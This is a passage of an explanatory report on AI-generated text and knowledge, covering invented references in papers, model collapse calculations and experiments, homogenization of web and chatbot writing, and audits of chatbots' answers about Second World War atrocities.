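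The explanations overlap, though, because a network that publishes millions of articles will be the main source on many obscure claims, whether or not it set out to fill a gap. Lawfare describes how AI systems can reinforce a false story once it has saturated fringe outlets. Journalists rarely publish a rebuttal of a minor event that never happened, so a planted account may remain the only one. The evidence so far suggests that mass publication has little effect on well-covered subjects and more on neglected ones.

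### What the safeguards catch

The simplest check on a reference is to look up its DOI. This catches made-up DOIs, but it misses fake references that have no DOI and those that use a real paper's DOI, as 4% of Ansari's examples did. Searching for the title and authors as well catches more. In some academic search tools, the model writes only a code for a document it has retrieved, and ordinary software replaces the code with the catalogue record. Tay thinks this almost eliminates invented references, though it cannot guarantee that the document supports the claim.

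Evidence on how well publishers check references is mixed. Grounded AI's chief executive told Naddaf and Quill that the company's tool flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published work, which suggests that publishers stop many. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85% of the invented references remained in the published versions. Both findings could be true, because a manuscript that a journal rejects over its references never becomes a published paper and so drops out of Zhao and colleagues' comparison.

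Index operators can refuse to create entries for references that match no known paper. Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two free scholarly databases, appear to follow this policy. But if their matching is too loose, they may attach an invented reference to a real paper with a similar title and inflate that paper's citation count. Deleting an invented paper's entry from Google Scholar would not remove it from the reference lists of papers that cite it, and the software could rebuild the entry from those lists.

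Journals can correct or retract those papers but seldom have. By February 2026, they had taken no action on over 98% of the papers in Topaz's audit. Two former medical journal editors, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, argue for retracting every such paper because authors are responsible for everything in it. Topaz prefers a correction when a paper has one or two invented references that are incidental, as in most of the papers his team found. Corrections can be quick. After the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac reported a garbled reference to his own preprint in January 2026, the *International Dental Journal* fixed it in March.

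A correction changes the publisher's copy but not the PDFs readers have already downloaded, the earlier preprint, training corpora already collected, or other papers that copied the reference. Topaz and colleagues want indexes to attach warnings that travel with each reference, which would reach some of these copies. Similarly, blocking the Pravda sites would not remove their stories from other sites that have repeated them.

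People named in fake references can often spot the fakes at once if they hear about them. The editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* emailed scholars whom a paper had falsely cited, according to Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026). Public denials can also help chatbots that search the web identify fake references. The paid version of ChatGPT sometimes told Tay that "Education governance and datafication" was fake, because it had found a social media post by the supposed authors.

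## What happens when models are trained on earlier models' text

Developers who collect web text today also collect generated articles, invented references and planted stories. A model trained on that text writes more text, which a later model may learn from. Two small calculations show that model collapse can happen in such a chain even if every model learns its training text perfectly.

### How a rare fact disappears

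Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents and only one gives the true founding date of Orrin Falls, 1868. A perfect model learns these proportions exactly, so each document it writes has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the date. It writes 1,000 documents, which become the whole corpus for the next model. The chance that none of them gives the date is

(1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.37

or about 37%. After that, no later model in the chain can recover the date, because nothing in its training text contains it.

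The expected number of documents with the date is still one, since the model may also write two or three. But although the count can rise and fall for many generations, once it reaches zero it stays there. Repeating the calculation gives a 53% chance of loss by the second generation and 84% by the tenth. A fact that starts in ten of the 1,000 documents has a 0.004% chance of disappearing in the first generation, but about an 18% chance of disappearing within ten generations.

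A fact is more likely to survive only if more documents mention it. Enlarging the corpus does not help if the fact still appears only once. With a million documents, the chance of losing it in one generation is (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, which is again 37%.

### How a distribution narrows

The other calculation starts with a normal distribution, or bell curve. It draws M numbers from that curve and fits a new one by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those M numbers most probable. It then draws M numbers from the new curve, fits another, and so on.

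The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. Their own mean always fits them at least as closely as the true mean does, so this variance comes out too small, on average by a factor of (M − 1)/M. After n generations the expected variance, as a share of the original, is

((M − 1) ÷ M)^n

With M and n both 100, this is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Values far from the centre become rare first.

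Dividing by M − 1 instead of M removes the bias, so the expected variance stays constant. But *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that the variance in any single chain still goes to zero. The average stays constant because the variance grows very large in a few chains while it shrinks in most. In the example above, the median chain would still fall to about 36% of its original variance.

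### The 2024 demonstration

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature* in 2024. They proved that both kinds of chain eventually collapse, using the unbiased variance estimate for the bell curve. They called the loss of rare content "early" collapse. In "late" collapse, a model's output bears little resemblance to the original data.

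They also tested a language model, Meta's OPT-125m, which was small even for its time at 125 million parameters. They first trained it further on wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Then they cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. They trained a fresh copy of OPT-125m on these continuations and repeated the process for nine generations.

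The researchers scored each generation of models by its perplexity on real Wikipedia text held back from training, where lower perplexity means better predictions. The model trained on real articles scored 34. When later generations trained without any of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When a random 10% of the original text was mixed in each time, the models got only slightly worse. Those models also made ten passes over their training text instead of five, so the 10% may not account for the whole difference.

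One prompt was about the builders of medieval church towers. The first models continued it with muddled sentences about churches, and the ninth generation produced text about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Overall, the output shifted towards text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, and it also included some errors that the first model would never have produced.

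### Replacing the archive or adding to it

In the two calculations and the harsher version of the experiment, each generation's text replaces the text before it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if developers keep the old text and add the new text to it.

They worked out the answer for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of d inputs. The first model learns its weights from T data points that contain random noise with variance σ². Each later model learns from points that the previous model generated, with fresh noise. If the new points replace the old ones, the expected error after n generations is

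σ²d ÷ (T − d − 1) × n

If all the points stay in the pool, it is

σ²d ÷ (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, the error is ten times its starting value with replacement and 1.55 times with accumulation. The error grows more slowly with accumulation because the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the pool when it arrives. It therefore shifts the weights by 1/i as much, and the error depends on the square of that shift.

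Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in small language models trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Prediction error rose when new stories replaced old ones and stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. In models that generated pictures of faces, error rose slowly even with accumulation, and the models seemed to stop producing minor details such as glasses.

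A larger pool of data was not enough on its own to prevent collapse. In a further test, the team discarded the original data but increased the amount of generated data with each generation. The error still grew without limit, though only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of generations.

The two studies reach different conclusions because the archive is discarded after every model in Shumailov's harsher setting and kept in full in Gerstgrasser's. The real web lies somewhere in between, since pages go offline all the time but anyone can still download Common Crawl's collections from before ChatGPT.

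*Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), a review of 28 papers on collapse, argues that accumulation is much closer than replacement to what developers do. Meta trained the first three versions of its Llama model on 1.4 trillion, 2 trillion and 15 trillion tokens, and the leading laboratories already hold large stores of older human writing. Schaeffer was also one of the lead researchers on Gerstgrasser's study. A developer could still choose replacement, and Musk's plan to have Grok rewrite the corpus and then retrain Grok on the result would come close.

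Schaeffer and colleagues also estimated how long complete collapse would take. In a chain like the Orrin Falls one, a larger corpus takes more generations, on average, to reach the point where every document is the same. With a corpus the size of the web, people could train trillions of models before noticing. But the 37% risk to a fact in a single document is the same for a corpus of any size, so rare facts start to disappear in the first generation even though complete collapse can be extremely remote.

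With accumulation, such a loss need not be permanent. A developer who trains on a sample of the pool may miss the one document about Orrin Falls, but the next sample may include it.

### Mixtures of human and generated text

Most training corpora will contain some new human writing as well as generated text. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, measured how much new human text it takes to keep rare words in circulation. Le trained a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* for 12 generations, and ran a parallel test with OPT-125m and Wikipedia text for 10. In the table, "coverage" is the share of the first corpus's rare words (those outside the 1,000 most common) that remained in the last corpus.

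| Training text in each generation | Coverage, trigram model | Coverage, OPT-125m |
|---|---|---|
| All generated | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| 10% new human text | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| 30% new human text | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 50% new human text | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| All earlier text kept | 1.00 | not tested |
| Generated, keeping the most probable half | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Generated, keeping a random half | 0.20 | 0.57 |

For the trigram model, random sampling explains nearly all of the loss. Le applied the reasoning from the Orrin Falls example to every word in the book, and the predictions were within 0.03 of the measured coverage in every generation. When trained only on generated text, OPT-125m kept far more rare words than this method predicted (0.59 instead of 0.33). Le thinks this is because each generation started from Meta's original parameters, which already encoded many of the words.

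Coverage counts the words in the training corpus, so it had to be 1.00 under accumulation, which keeps all the original text. The trigram model still became worse at predicting human writing, and its perplexity on human text rose by about 30%.

In Le's tests, developers could control the proportion of human text. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied the harder case in which developers cannot tell human data from AI-generated data. Each new batch mixes the two, all batches are kept, and a program refits a bell curve to the whole pool. For each batch, Turgeman and Tirer multiplied its share of human data by the fraction of the pool that the batch makes up. They proved that the fitted curve converges on the true one exactly when the running total of these products grows without limit.

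Any constant share of human data meets this condition. If batches are equal in size, the t-th batch makes up roughly 1/t of the pool when it is added, so a steady 10% human share adds up to about 0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit. If the human share halved with every batch, the total would stay finite and some error would remain permanently.

Convergence can be very slow, though. It proceeds at the best possible rate while less than half of each batch is generated, and slows as the generated share rises further. Graphite estimates that about half of new English articles are generated. A threshold for bell curves may not apply to language models, but it gives developers some reason to identify generated text even if the mixture would eventually correct itself.

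In other, less reassuring theoretical work, Dohmatob and colleagues found that as little as 1% generated data can make additional training data less useful for a large model, a result discussed by Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) in *Position*. Much depends on where the generated data comes from. In Turgeman and Tirer's model, the generator improves as human data accumulates, so its later output is better. If the generated data stays as flawed as it was initially, adding more cannot correct the flaws.

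### Several models feeding one another

A web crawl contains text from many companies' models, and Dolezal and colleagues left open whether collapse would persist in such a mixture. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) found in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* that a model can benefit from another model's text by learning things its own training data lacked, but that the models also become more alike on tasks they share.

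In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. After each round, they pooled and shuffled the copies' output, then divided it again as training text for the next round. A single model did best over the first few rounds, but its perplexity then rose quickly. Four models did best on average over ten rounds. The group of 16 started badly but improved. Adding 10% original text each round helped, but less than using more models.

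These groups were less diverse than the real market because all the copies began with the same parameters and trained on random portions of the same articles. Each of the 16 copies also trained on only a sixteenth of the text per round, so it may have deteriorated more slowly because it changed less.

The benefit may also wear off as models train on one another's output. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, analysed networks in which each model trains on its own source of real data and on other models' output. The network stays stable if each model gives generated data a small enough weight, and the safe weight is lower when models respond more strongly to one another. Even in a stable network, exchanging data shrinks the differences between the models. If one company trained a model on Polish archives and another trained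 one on German archives, the models would start with different emphases on the same war, but would lose some of that difference by training on each other's text.

### Filters and verification

Developers rarely train on raw text. They remove duplicates, spam and pages that look badly written, and many of these filters favour text that resembles other text. Le's results in the table show that this preference can reduce coverage of rare words. Coverage fell to 0.05 when OPT-125m trained on the half of its output that it rated most probable, but was 0.57 when half was discarded at random. A filter that favoured rare words in the trigram model's output kept more of those words but also more errors, and the model's predictions of human text got worse faster.

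Filters can also remove authentic minority writing. Jarvis and colleagues give the example of the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a widely used training set whose makers discarded every page containing any of about 400 "bad words". This removed a lot of abuse, but also pages where minority groups had reclaimed those words.

Detectors of generated text have a similar weakness. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a method that uses detectors to give machine-written text less weight in training. But Visokay and colleagues found that detectors' accuracy varies by language, and that false alarms vary with the type of site and text length. A developer who dropped every flagged page would therefore lose more human writing from some parts of the web than from others.

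Verification is more promising because it tests whether text is correct rather than whether it looks typical. A computer can run a generated program or check a calculation, but it can't check the founding date of Orrin Falls without a record of the founding. If the minutes are missing from the corpus, the verifier may not have them either. Le cites a finding by Yi and colleagues that a verifier can improve a model only up to the verifier's own level.

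### Deliberate synthetic data and undisclosed corpora

Laboratories also generate training text on purpose. Wei and colleagues mention Orca, which its developers trained on answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Phi-3, a small Microsoft model that performs well for its size and relied heavily on text from larger models. Vu and colleagues write that Phi's makers used synthetic data to fill gaps in the original corpus's coverage of mathematical reasoning.

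The success of these models shows that generated text is not harmful in itself. Their developers chose the subjects and used stronger models to teach weaker ones. A web crawl has neither advantage, since a page about a small town may come from an old, cheap model that nobody supervised. Training on arithmetic exercises also does little to preserve facts about small towns.

Little is known about how developers handle AI-generated web pages in current training corpora. Vu and colleagues compared the documents that developers published with successive models. OpenAI listed the main sources for GPT-3, including Common Crawl and Wikipedia, but gave no such information for GPT-4. Meta named its datasets for the first Llama, but for Llama 3 it mentioned only "a variety of data sources" with knowledge up to the end of 2023. Papers on models released after 2023 generally omit details of the training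 data, possibly because of copyright lawsuits.

The documents suggest that developers reuse old data and add new web text, which supports the accumulation view. They do not state how much of the new text is generated, whether developers remove any of it, or how much weight they give to older writing. An outsider could not easily learn these things from a corpus alone. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting such contamination, notes that earlier studies of collapse gave no procedure for judging an unlabelled corpus.

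### What average scores miss

The best models have kept improving while generated text has spread across the web, which is strong evidence against a general collapse so far but weak evidence about whether models are losing rare facts. Suppose one question in 1,000 on a general test concerns small-town history, and a model goes from answering half of those questions correctly to none. Its overall score falls by 0.05 percentage points, which a slight improvement in algebra would offset.

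Schaeffer and colleagues also distinguish average error from error on rare data. They don't expect average error to rise catastrophically, but they do expect models to lose some rare content. They can't tell how much or how fast. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) likewise conclude in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that existing evaluations hide what happens to rarely mentioned knowledge.

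Another reason small languages are at risk is that a few thousand generated pages can make up a large share of their online text, as with Greenlandic. Jarvis and colleagues argue that cheap generated text could therefore overwhelm small languages sooner than larger ones, and that their speakers can least afford to collect more human writing.

The evidence for this is thin. Jarvis and colleagues ran a preliminary test with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on sentences in several languages that use the Latin alphabet. When they mixed in generated samples, the languages' perplexity scores moved closer together, and Swedish and Polish shifted most. But GPT-2 had learned almost entirely from English, and neither Swedish nor Polish is a small language online. They say proper experiments on languages with little data are missing, and they call for them.

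So far, Visokay and colleagues have found generated text to be more common on English pages than on pages in other languages. The average for other languages includes German as well as Greenlandic, so it is weak evidence about the smallest ones. Users usually tell a model which language to write in, and Jarvis and colleagues accept that this could slow the loss.

Minority accounts could disappear from models the way rare words do, but even a balanced corpus can lead to a skewed model. Jarvis and colleagues describe an experiment in which Wang and colleagues repeatedly retrained GPT-2, starting from a politically balanced set of American news articles. The model drifted towards the right-leaning outlets. This suggests that an account's survival depends on more than its share of the documents.

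### Direct measurements of lost facts

Perplexity is a poor measure of factual loss because a model can write fluently and get the facts wrong. *ForTIFAI* (2025) introduced a test that gives a model a passage and two possible next sentences, one true and one false. In one example, the sentences differ on whether a heavy-metal album was the band's second collaboration with a producer or its first. The model passes if it assigns the true sentence a higher probability.

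Le measured the loss of facts most directly, by inventing 2,000 people and assigning each to one of 50 cities. The model, OPT-125m, could not have known about these people beforehand. The training text mentioned the 200 most prominent people hundreds of times each, the next 800 a few times and the other 1,000 about once. After several generations, Le asked the model where each person lived.

Models that trained only on fresh, accurate text got 55% of the cities right. Accuracy was 32% when the previous model had written half of the training text, and 19% when it had written 70%. Accuracy on the 200 most prominent people barely declined over ten generations, so a test covering only them would have missed almost all of the damage.

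These results are for chains in which each generation started from Meta's original parameters. When each model continued from its predecessor's parameters, it got 65% right with 30% fresh text, better than the models with only fresh text, because it could add new facts to those it already had. It's unclear which design is closer to what developers do. Vu and colleagues write that developers generally start a new version from the old one's parameters, but Schaeffer and colleagues know of no leading model built that way.

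Inheriting an earlier model's parameters can make a model more likely to repeat outdated facts. In Le's experiment, 40% of the people moved to another city between generations. When 30% of the training text was fresh, models that inherited parameters gave an outdated city for 21% of the people, compared with 8% for models trained from scratch. Models trained only on fresh text did so for at most 3%. A model can similarly keep repeating a date or death toll after historians have corrected it.

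Le also tested real text, using abstracts of language-technology papers written after OPT-125m's training data ended. With 30% fresh text, models that restarted each time gave the correct word about 19% less probability than models with only fresh text did when the word was common, and about 38% less when it was rare.

All of these measurements come from a small model in a laboratory. Le's mixtures also omitted earlier human text, which real developers probably keep. No comparable measurement seems to exist for successive commercial models, and while developers keep their training data secret, a decline in one of these models would be hard to attribute to generated text. A commercial model can also look up a fact that its parameters have lost, if a page containing the fact still exists and the search finds it. Huang and colleagues' simulations suggest that retrieval could also work less well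 on articles a model has rewritten.

### Who writes the new human text

Nearly all of this research takes new human writing as given. Le points out that people may write less, or copy more from models, when asking a model is easier than researching the answer themselves. In Le's theoretical setup, each person either researches a fact at a cost c, measured as a fraction of what the right answer is worth, or asks a model for free. Everyone then writes down what they learned, and the next model trains on that writing.

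While the model is accurate, more people ask it, so less of the new text comes from research and accuracy falls. Once accuracy drops below 1 − c, where c is the effort of research as a fraction of the value of a correct answer, research becomes the better choice and people return to it. The model's accuracy therefore settles at 1 − c. If c is 0.3, the model is right 70% of the time, and people are no better off than before it existed.

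That result assumes that research costs everyone the same. If costs vary, people with high research costs still gain from the model. Everyone can gain if the cost of checking an answer is low. With a checking cost of 0.05, accuracy settles at about 93%, because people who check catch the model's errors and write down the corrected facts. Checking stops being worthwhile once it costs more than c × (1 − c), or 0.21 in this example. Opening a scan of the 1868 minutes is well below that limit, but driving to the county archive may be above it. Le has simulated these choices but has not tested them with real people.

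## Whether accounts are becoming more alike

In laboratory experiments, models produce less varied text when each one trains on text from the one before. Researchers have also looked for a loss of variety, which they call homogenization, in web pages and chatbots' answers. The term covers wording, style, content and viewpoint, and texts can become more alike in one of these without becoming more alike in the others.

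Researchers measure wording by counting particular words and phrases. They measure style, which includes sentence patterns, punctuation and tone, by comparing short strings of characters or using a program that scores how positive a text sounds. They measure content by splitting texts into separate claims and counting the distinct ones, or by comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They measure viewpoint by checking a text against reference accounts written from different positions. Texts with similar wording can still differ in viewpoint, as when two histories of a war use the same stock phrases but blame opposite sides.

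### Measuring similarity

Many of these studies use mean pairwise cosine similarity. Cosine similarity, which also served to compare Grokipedia with Wikipedia, is highest when two embeddings point in the same direction. A set of n texts has n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so the mean is

mean similarity = sum of the similarities of all pairs ÷ (n(n − 1) ÷ 2)

Take three accounts of the founding of Orrin Falls, the invented town:

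- A: "Settlers founded the town at a meeting in 1868."
- B: "The town dates from 1868, when settlers met and agreed to form it."
- C: "In 1868 newcomers met without the mill families and voted themselves a town."

This example uses embeddings of two numbers each, though real ones have hundreds. Let A be (1, 0), B be (0.96, 0.28) and C be (0.6, 0.8). The similarities are 0.96 for A and B, 0.60 for A and C, and 0.80 for B and C, so the mean is 0.79. If a website replaces C with a copy of B, the mean rises to 0.97 and the story no longer includes the mill families.

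The mean can also rise when no account is lost. If C stays online and other sites add two more copies of B, the mean rises from 0.79 to 0.89. The measure can miss important differences too. Changing 1868 to 1851 in account A would usually move its embedding very little.

### Six tests on new websites

Dolezal and colleagues estimated how many new English sites contain AI text and tested six effects that people commonly expect such text to have. They calculated one measure per effect for each month's sample of sites, then checked whether it rose or fell with the amount of AI text. They also surveyed 853 American adults about the same effects, with about 300 people rating each one.

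| Expected effect | Respondents who agreed | Measure | Correlation with AI text | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer distinct ideas and viewpoints | 60.9% | Mean pairwise cosine similarity | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| More factual errors | 75.1% | Share of checked claims found false | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| More cheerful writing | 72.0% | Share of pages with positive sentiment | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
| Fewer links to sources | 69.9% | Outbound links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 |
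| Longer text that says less | 60.7% | How far software can compress the text | −0.02 | 0.89 |
| Loss of individual style | 83.0% | Overlap in three-character strings | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the two things were unrelated. Dolezal and colleagues treated values below 0.05 as significant. Only the results for similarity and cheerfulness qualify, and both also fall below 0.008, the stricter limit statisticians often use for six tests at once.

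Most respondents expected all six harms, but the tests did not confirm four of them, including the one respondents expected most, a loss of individual style. The published survey shares for factual errors add up to 110%, so the 75.1% figure may be wrong, but it would still be a majority if it were ten points too high. Among respondents who either agreed or disagreed, those who seldom used AI agreed with the statements more often than regular users did (88% versus 76%).

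Generated and AI-assisted sites had an average similarity to one another of 0.0701, 33% higher than the 0.0526 for other sites. Both scores are very low because randomly chosen sites mostly cover unrelated subjects, so the test can't show whether two accounts of the same event have become more alike. The generated and AI-assisted sites may score higher only because more of them sell similar services. They also scored 107% higher on positive sentiment (0.70 against 0.34), which could have the same explanation, since sales copy is positive whether a person or an AI writes it.

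The effect on the web as a whole would be smaller than 33%. Suppose 35% of sites are AI-generated or AI-assisted, as the team estimated for mid-2025. If a mixed pair, with one such site and one human-written site, is no more alike than two human-written sites, average similarity across all sites rises by 4%. If mixed pairs fall halfway between human-written pairs and AI pairs, it rises by 12%.

Some of the four negative results come from weak tests. Fifty people each checked claims from five articles for factual errors. That makes at most 250 articles, or fewer than eight a month, so the test could easily have missed a moderate increase in errors. The style measure recorded which three-character strings appeared in the first 2,000 characters of a page, but not how often, so it would largely miss the difference between using a word once and using it five times. Elsewhere, the paper describes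 this measure as a comparison of style embeddings, which would be a different test.

### Why the monthly correlations cannot show cause

The amount of AI text rose over almost the whole period, so it will correlate with anything else that rose. If the AI share and average similarity both rose linearly, their correlation would be exactly 1, whatever caused either increase. For instance, the Wayback Machine might have captured a growing proportion of business sites, which resemble one another and often use models. Similarity and AI text would then have risen together even if models had no effect on similarity.

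The p-values are also too low. The standard calculation treats the 33 months as independent observations, but neighbouring months tend to be alike, so they contain less information than 33 independent observations would. Researchers can reduce both problems by removing the trend from each series before correlating them, or by correlating the month-to-month changes. Dolezal and colleagues describe only a plain correlation. A shared trend can hide an effect as well as create a false one, so this weakness also applies to the four negative results.

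Comparing generated sites with other sites from the same months controls for the time trend but not for the difference in subject matter. A better test would compare human-written and generated pages on the same subject, or follow sites whose owners switched to writing with a model.

### Wording on the web, in news and in speech

The evidence for a change in wording is stronger. In the Pew study, Bestvater and colleagues counted four features of English web pages published since ChatGPT's release:

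| Uses per 10,000 words | Early 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 11.2 |
| Oxford commas | 34.0 | 55.5 |
| 27 words and phrases that models favour, such as "delve" and "tapestry" | 11.9 | 26.0 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The features rose at different times. Use of the favoured words had reached 21.4 by late 2023 and has changed much less since, while em dashes did not become clearly more common until 2025. The early 2023 figures are less reliable because they could include only pages from the few months since ChatGPT's release. The word list also contains ordinary words such as "key" and "significant", whose use could have risen for other reasons.

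Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, dealt with that last problem by comparing words that AI favours with other words. Juzek took up to 100,000 news sentences from 2020 and 2021 in each language, gave GPT-4.1-mini the first half of each sentence and had it write the rest. Each language's list consisted of the words that the model used far more often than the original journalists did. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's continuations and 16 of the human ones. Verbs with that meaning ranked among the 200 most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages.

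Juzek then tracked the 20 words the model favoured most in each language in real news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, their frequency rose by 15.1% on average, while the frequency of words that the model and the journalists had used equally often fell by 4.5%. The increase was 25.5% in English and 70.8% in German. The favoured words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight, including Persian, Japanese and Korean.

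A general trend in the news would probably have affected both sets of words, so comparing them gives better evidence than a simple before-and-after count. However, the mix of news sites in the collection changed over time, and Juzek could not control for that. Some of the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. The lists also partly reflect one company's models, since a ranking based on Google's Gemini correlated at only 0.46 with the GPT ranking.

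People may also be picking up these words themselves. Juzek cites studies by Yakura and colleagues and by Anderson and colleagues that report similar shifts in spoken English, including unscripted speech, where speakers can't paste in a model's text. Repeated exposure is a plausible cause, because familiar words are easier to process and come to seem more acceptable.

Writers can share vocabulary and still report different things. Juzek cites a study of English news by Fitterer and colleagues that found more model-style vocabulary but no clear evidence of homogenization. Models can even add accounts while making the wording more uniform. Dolezal and colleagues note that models help people write in a second language or with limited literacy, and Juzek cites a finding by Kobak and colleagues that scientists at universities in non-English-speaking countries adopted model-style words more. If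 a Ukrainian local historian publishes in English with a model's help, the prose may sound like everyone else's, but English readers gain an account they did not have. None of these studies counted how many people published something only because a model helped them.

### Ideas in chatbots' answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested whether models also repeat ideas. They collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot and picked 100 for their main tests. Each model answered each request 50 times, with settings that encourage variety. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models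 may resemble one another because their developers use similar data or train on text from other models.

Jiang and colleagues compared these scores with a range of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers, most of which respond to different requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this comparison makes the models look more repetitive than they are, because any two answers to the same request will share a subject and a format. They measured pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% exceeded 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a setting meant to increase variety. So the models do repeat ideas, but less than the original comparison suggested. The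 current version of *Artificial Hivemind* states that the random pairs are only a guide to the scale.

Both teams studied answers to a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two main groups of answers, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label 2,150 of the answers from Jiang's study and found that 90% compared time to a river, only 3% compared it to weaving, and the rest used many rare alternatives.

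People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and perhaps most people would give the same answer today. Neither study shows whether they would, because neither has a usable set of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowd workers but discarded it because they suspected most of the submissions came from language models.

They also tested whether different instructions could restore variety. Asking for a startling image from a poet who avoids clichés, or for something other than the obvious answer, reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a model could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could have been chance. Such instructions would need changing for history, because asking for an unexpected founding date invites an error. Asking how the mill families saw the meeting might instead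 bring up a neglected account.

### Claims about the world

The lack of a comparison with human writing matters for history too, because accounts of the past were never as varied as the people who lived through it. School textbooks have long given whole countries one version of events, and hundreds of newspapers can run a news agency's report almost unchanged. Accounts written by models could be less varied than an ideal library and still more varied than the textbook they replace. No study here compares them with textbooks or agency reports, but one does compare them with web pages.

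Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, gave 27 models 200 differently worded prompts on each of 155 topics, including historical events and people from 12 countries. A program split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims, and another grouped claims that implied each other. They then measured the variety of claims on each topic with Hill–Shannon diversity:

diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

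Here pᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group i. If four different claims about a town appear equally often in a model's output, the diversity is 4. If one claim makes up 70% of the total and the other three make up 10% each, the diversity is about 2.6.

Diversity rose between models released in late 2022 and those from 2025 in every family tested except Qwen. The highest-scoring model, GPT-5, had an average diversity score of 2,621 per topic. The top 40 Google results averaged 3,110, about 19% more, and the real gap is probably larger because of how the team matched the samples. Few people read 40 pages or send 200 prompts, so these figures describe what a large group of users would see collectively. The measure also counts true and false claims equally, so a model could raise its score by inventing things.

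Retrieval increased diversity considerably, while larger models produced less diverse text than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models repeat the same statements because they memorise more. They warn that retrieval could lose its advantage if generated text comes to dominate the pages that models look up.

The benefit of retrieval also varied by topic, and was greatest for general topics and those about a few countries, including the United States, probably because the team ran its searches from there. For topics from eight countries, the team also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English articles significantly more for five countries, and the local-language articles significantly more for none. Because all the prompts were in English, the comparison shows what English-speaking users are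 likely to miss, but not what a model would say in the local language.

*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) tested frontier models in two domains and found that they often reduced a large range of valid answers to a small standard set. This is compatible with greater variety than in 2022, because a model can give more varied answers than its predecessors and still omit most of the correct answers it could give.

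### How models tell the past

Audits of chatbots' answers about history have found differences as often as similarities. Makhortykh and colleagues, whose audit found ChatGPT's imprecise death toll for Babyn Yar, put 74 questions about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine to the 2023 versions of Bing Chat, Google's Bard and ChatGPT in English, Ukrainian and Russian. They compared the 666 answers with a baseline drawn from Western and Ukrainian experts, and published the audit in April 2026.

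The best combinations of chatbot and language agreed fully with the baseline only about half the time. Bard in Russian and Bing Chat in Ukrainian did so in at most about 30% of answers. The chatbots did best on general questions about the Holocaust, where Bard and ChatGPT were right about 70% of the time in English, and worse on less famous events such as the 1941 pogrom in Lviv. ChatGPT gave no fully correct answers in Ukrainian about atrocities against Ukrainians.

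More than half of Bard's answers contained fabrications, including quotations from witnesses who never existed. Bard also produced the claim that Ukrainians took part in killing Jews only once, in the Lviv pogrom, which leaves out local participation in every other massacre.

The facts in Bard's answers varied, but the moral language was often interchangeable. In all three languages, Bard called different atrocities "dark chapters" and usually closed with a lesson about remembering them. But more than 80% of its English answers about particular atrocities against Poles included a moral judgment, about four times the share in Russian. The language of the question could lead a reader to think that one massacre mattered more than another.

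Makhortykh and colleagues asked each question only once, so chance may explain some of these differences. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) reports that answers on disputed subjects differed between Romanian, Hungarian and Russian, but also changed with the format of the question and between identical runs.

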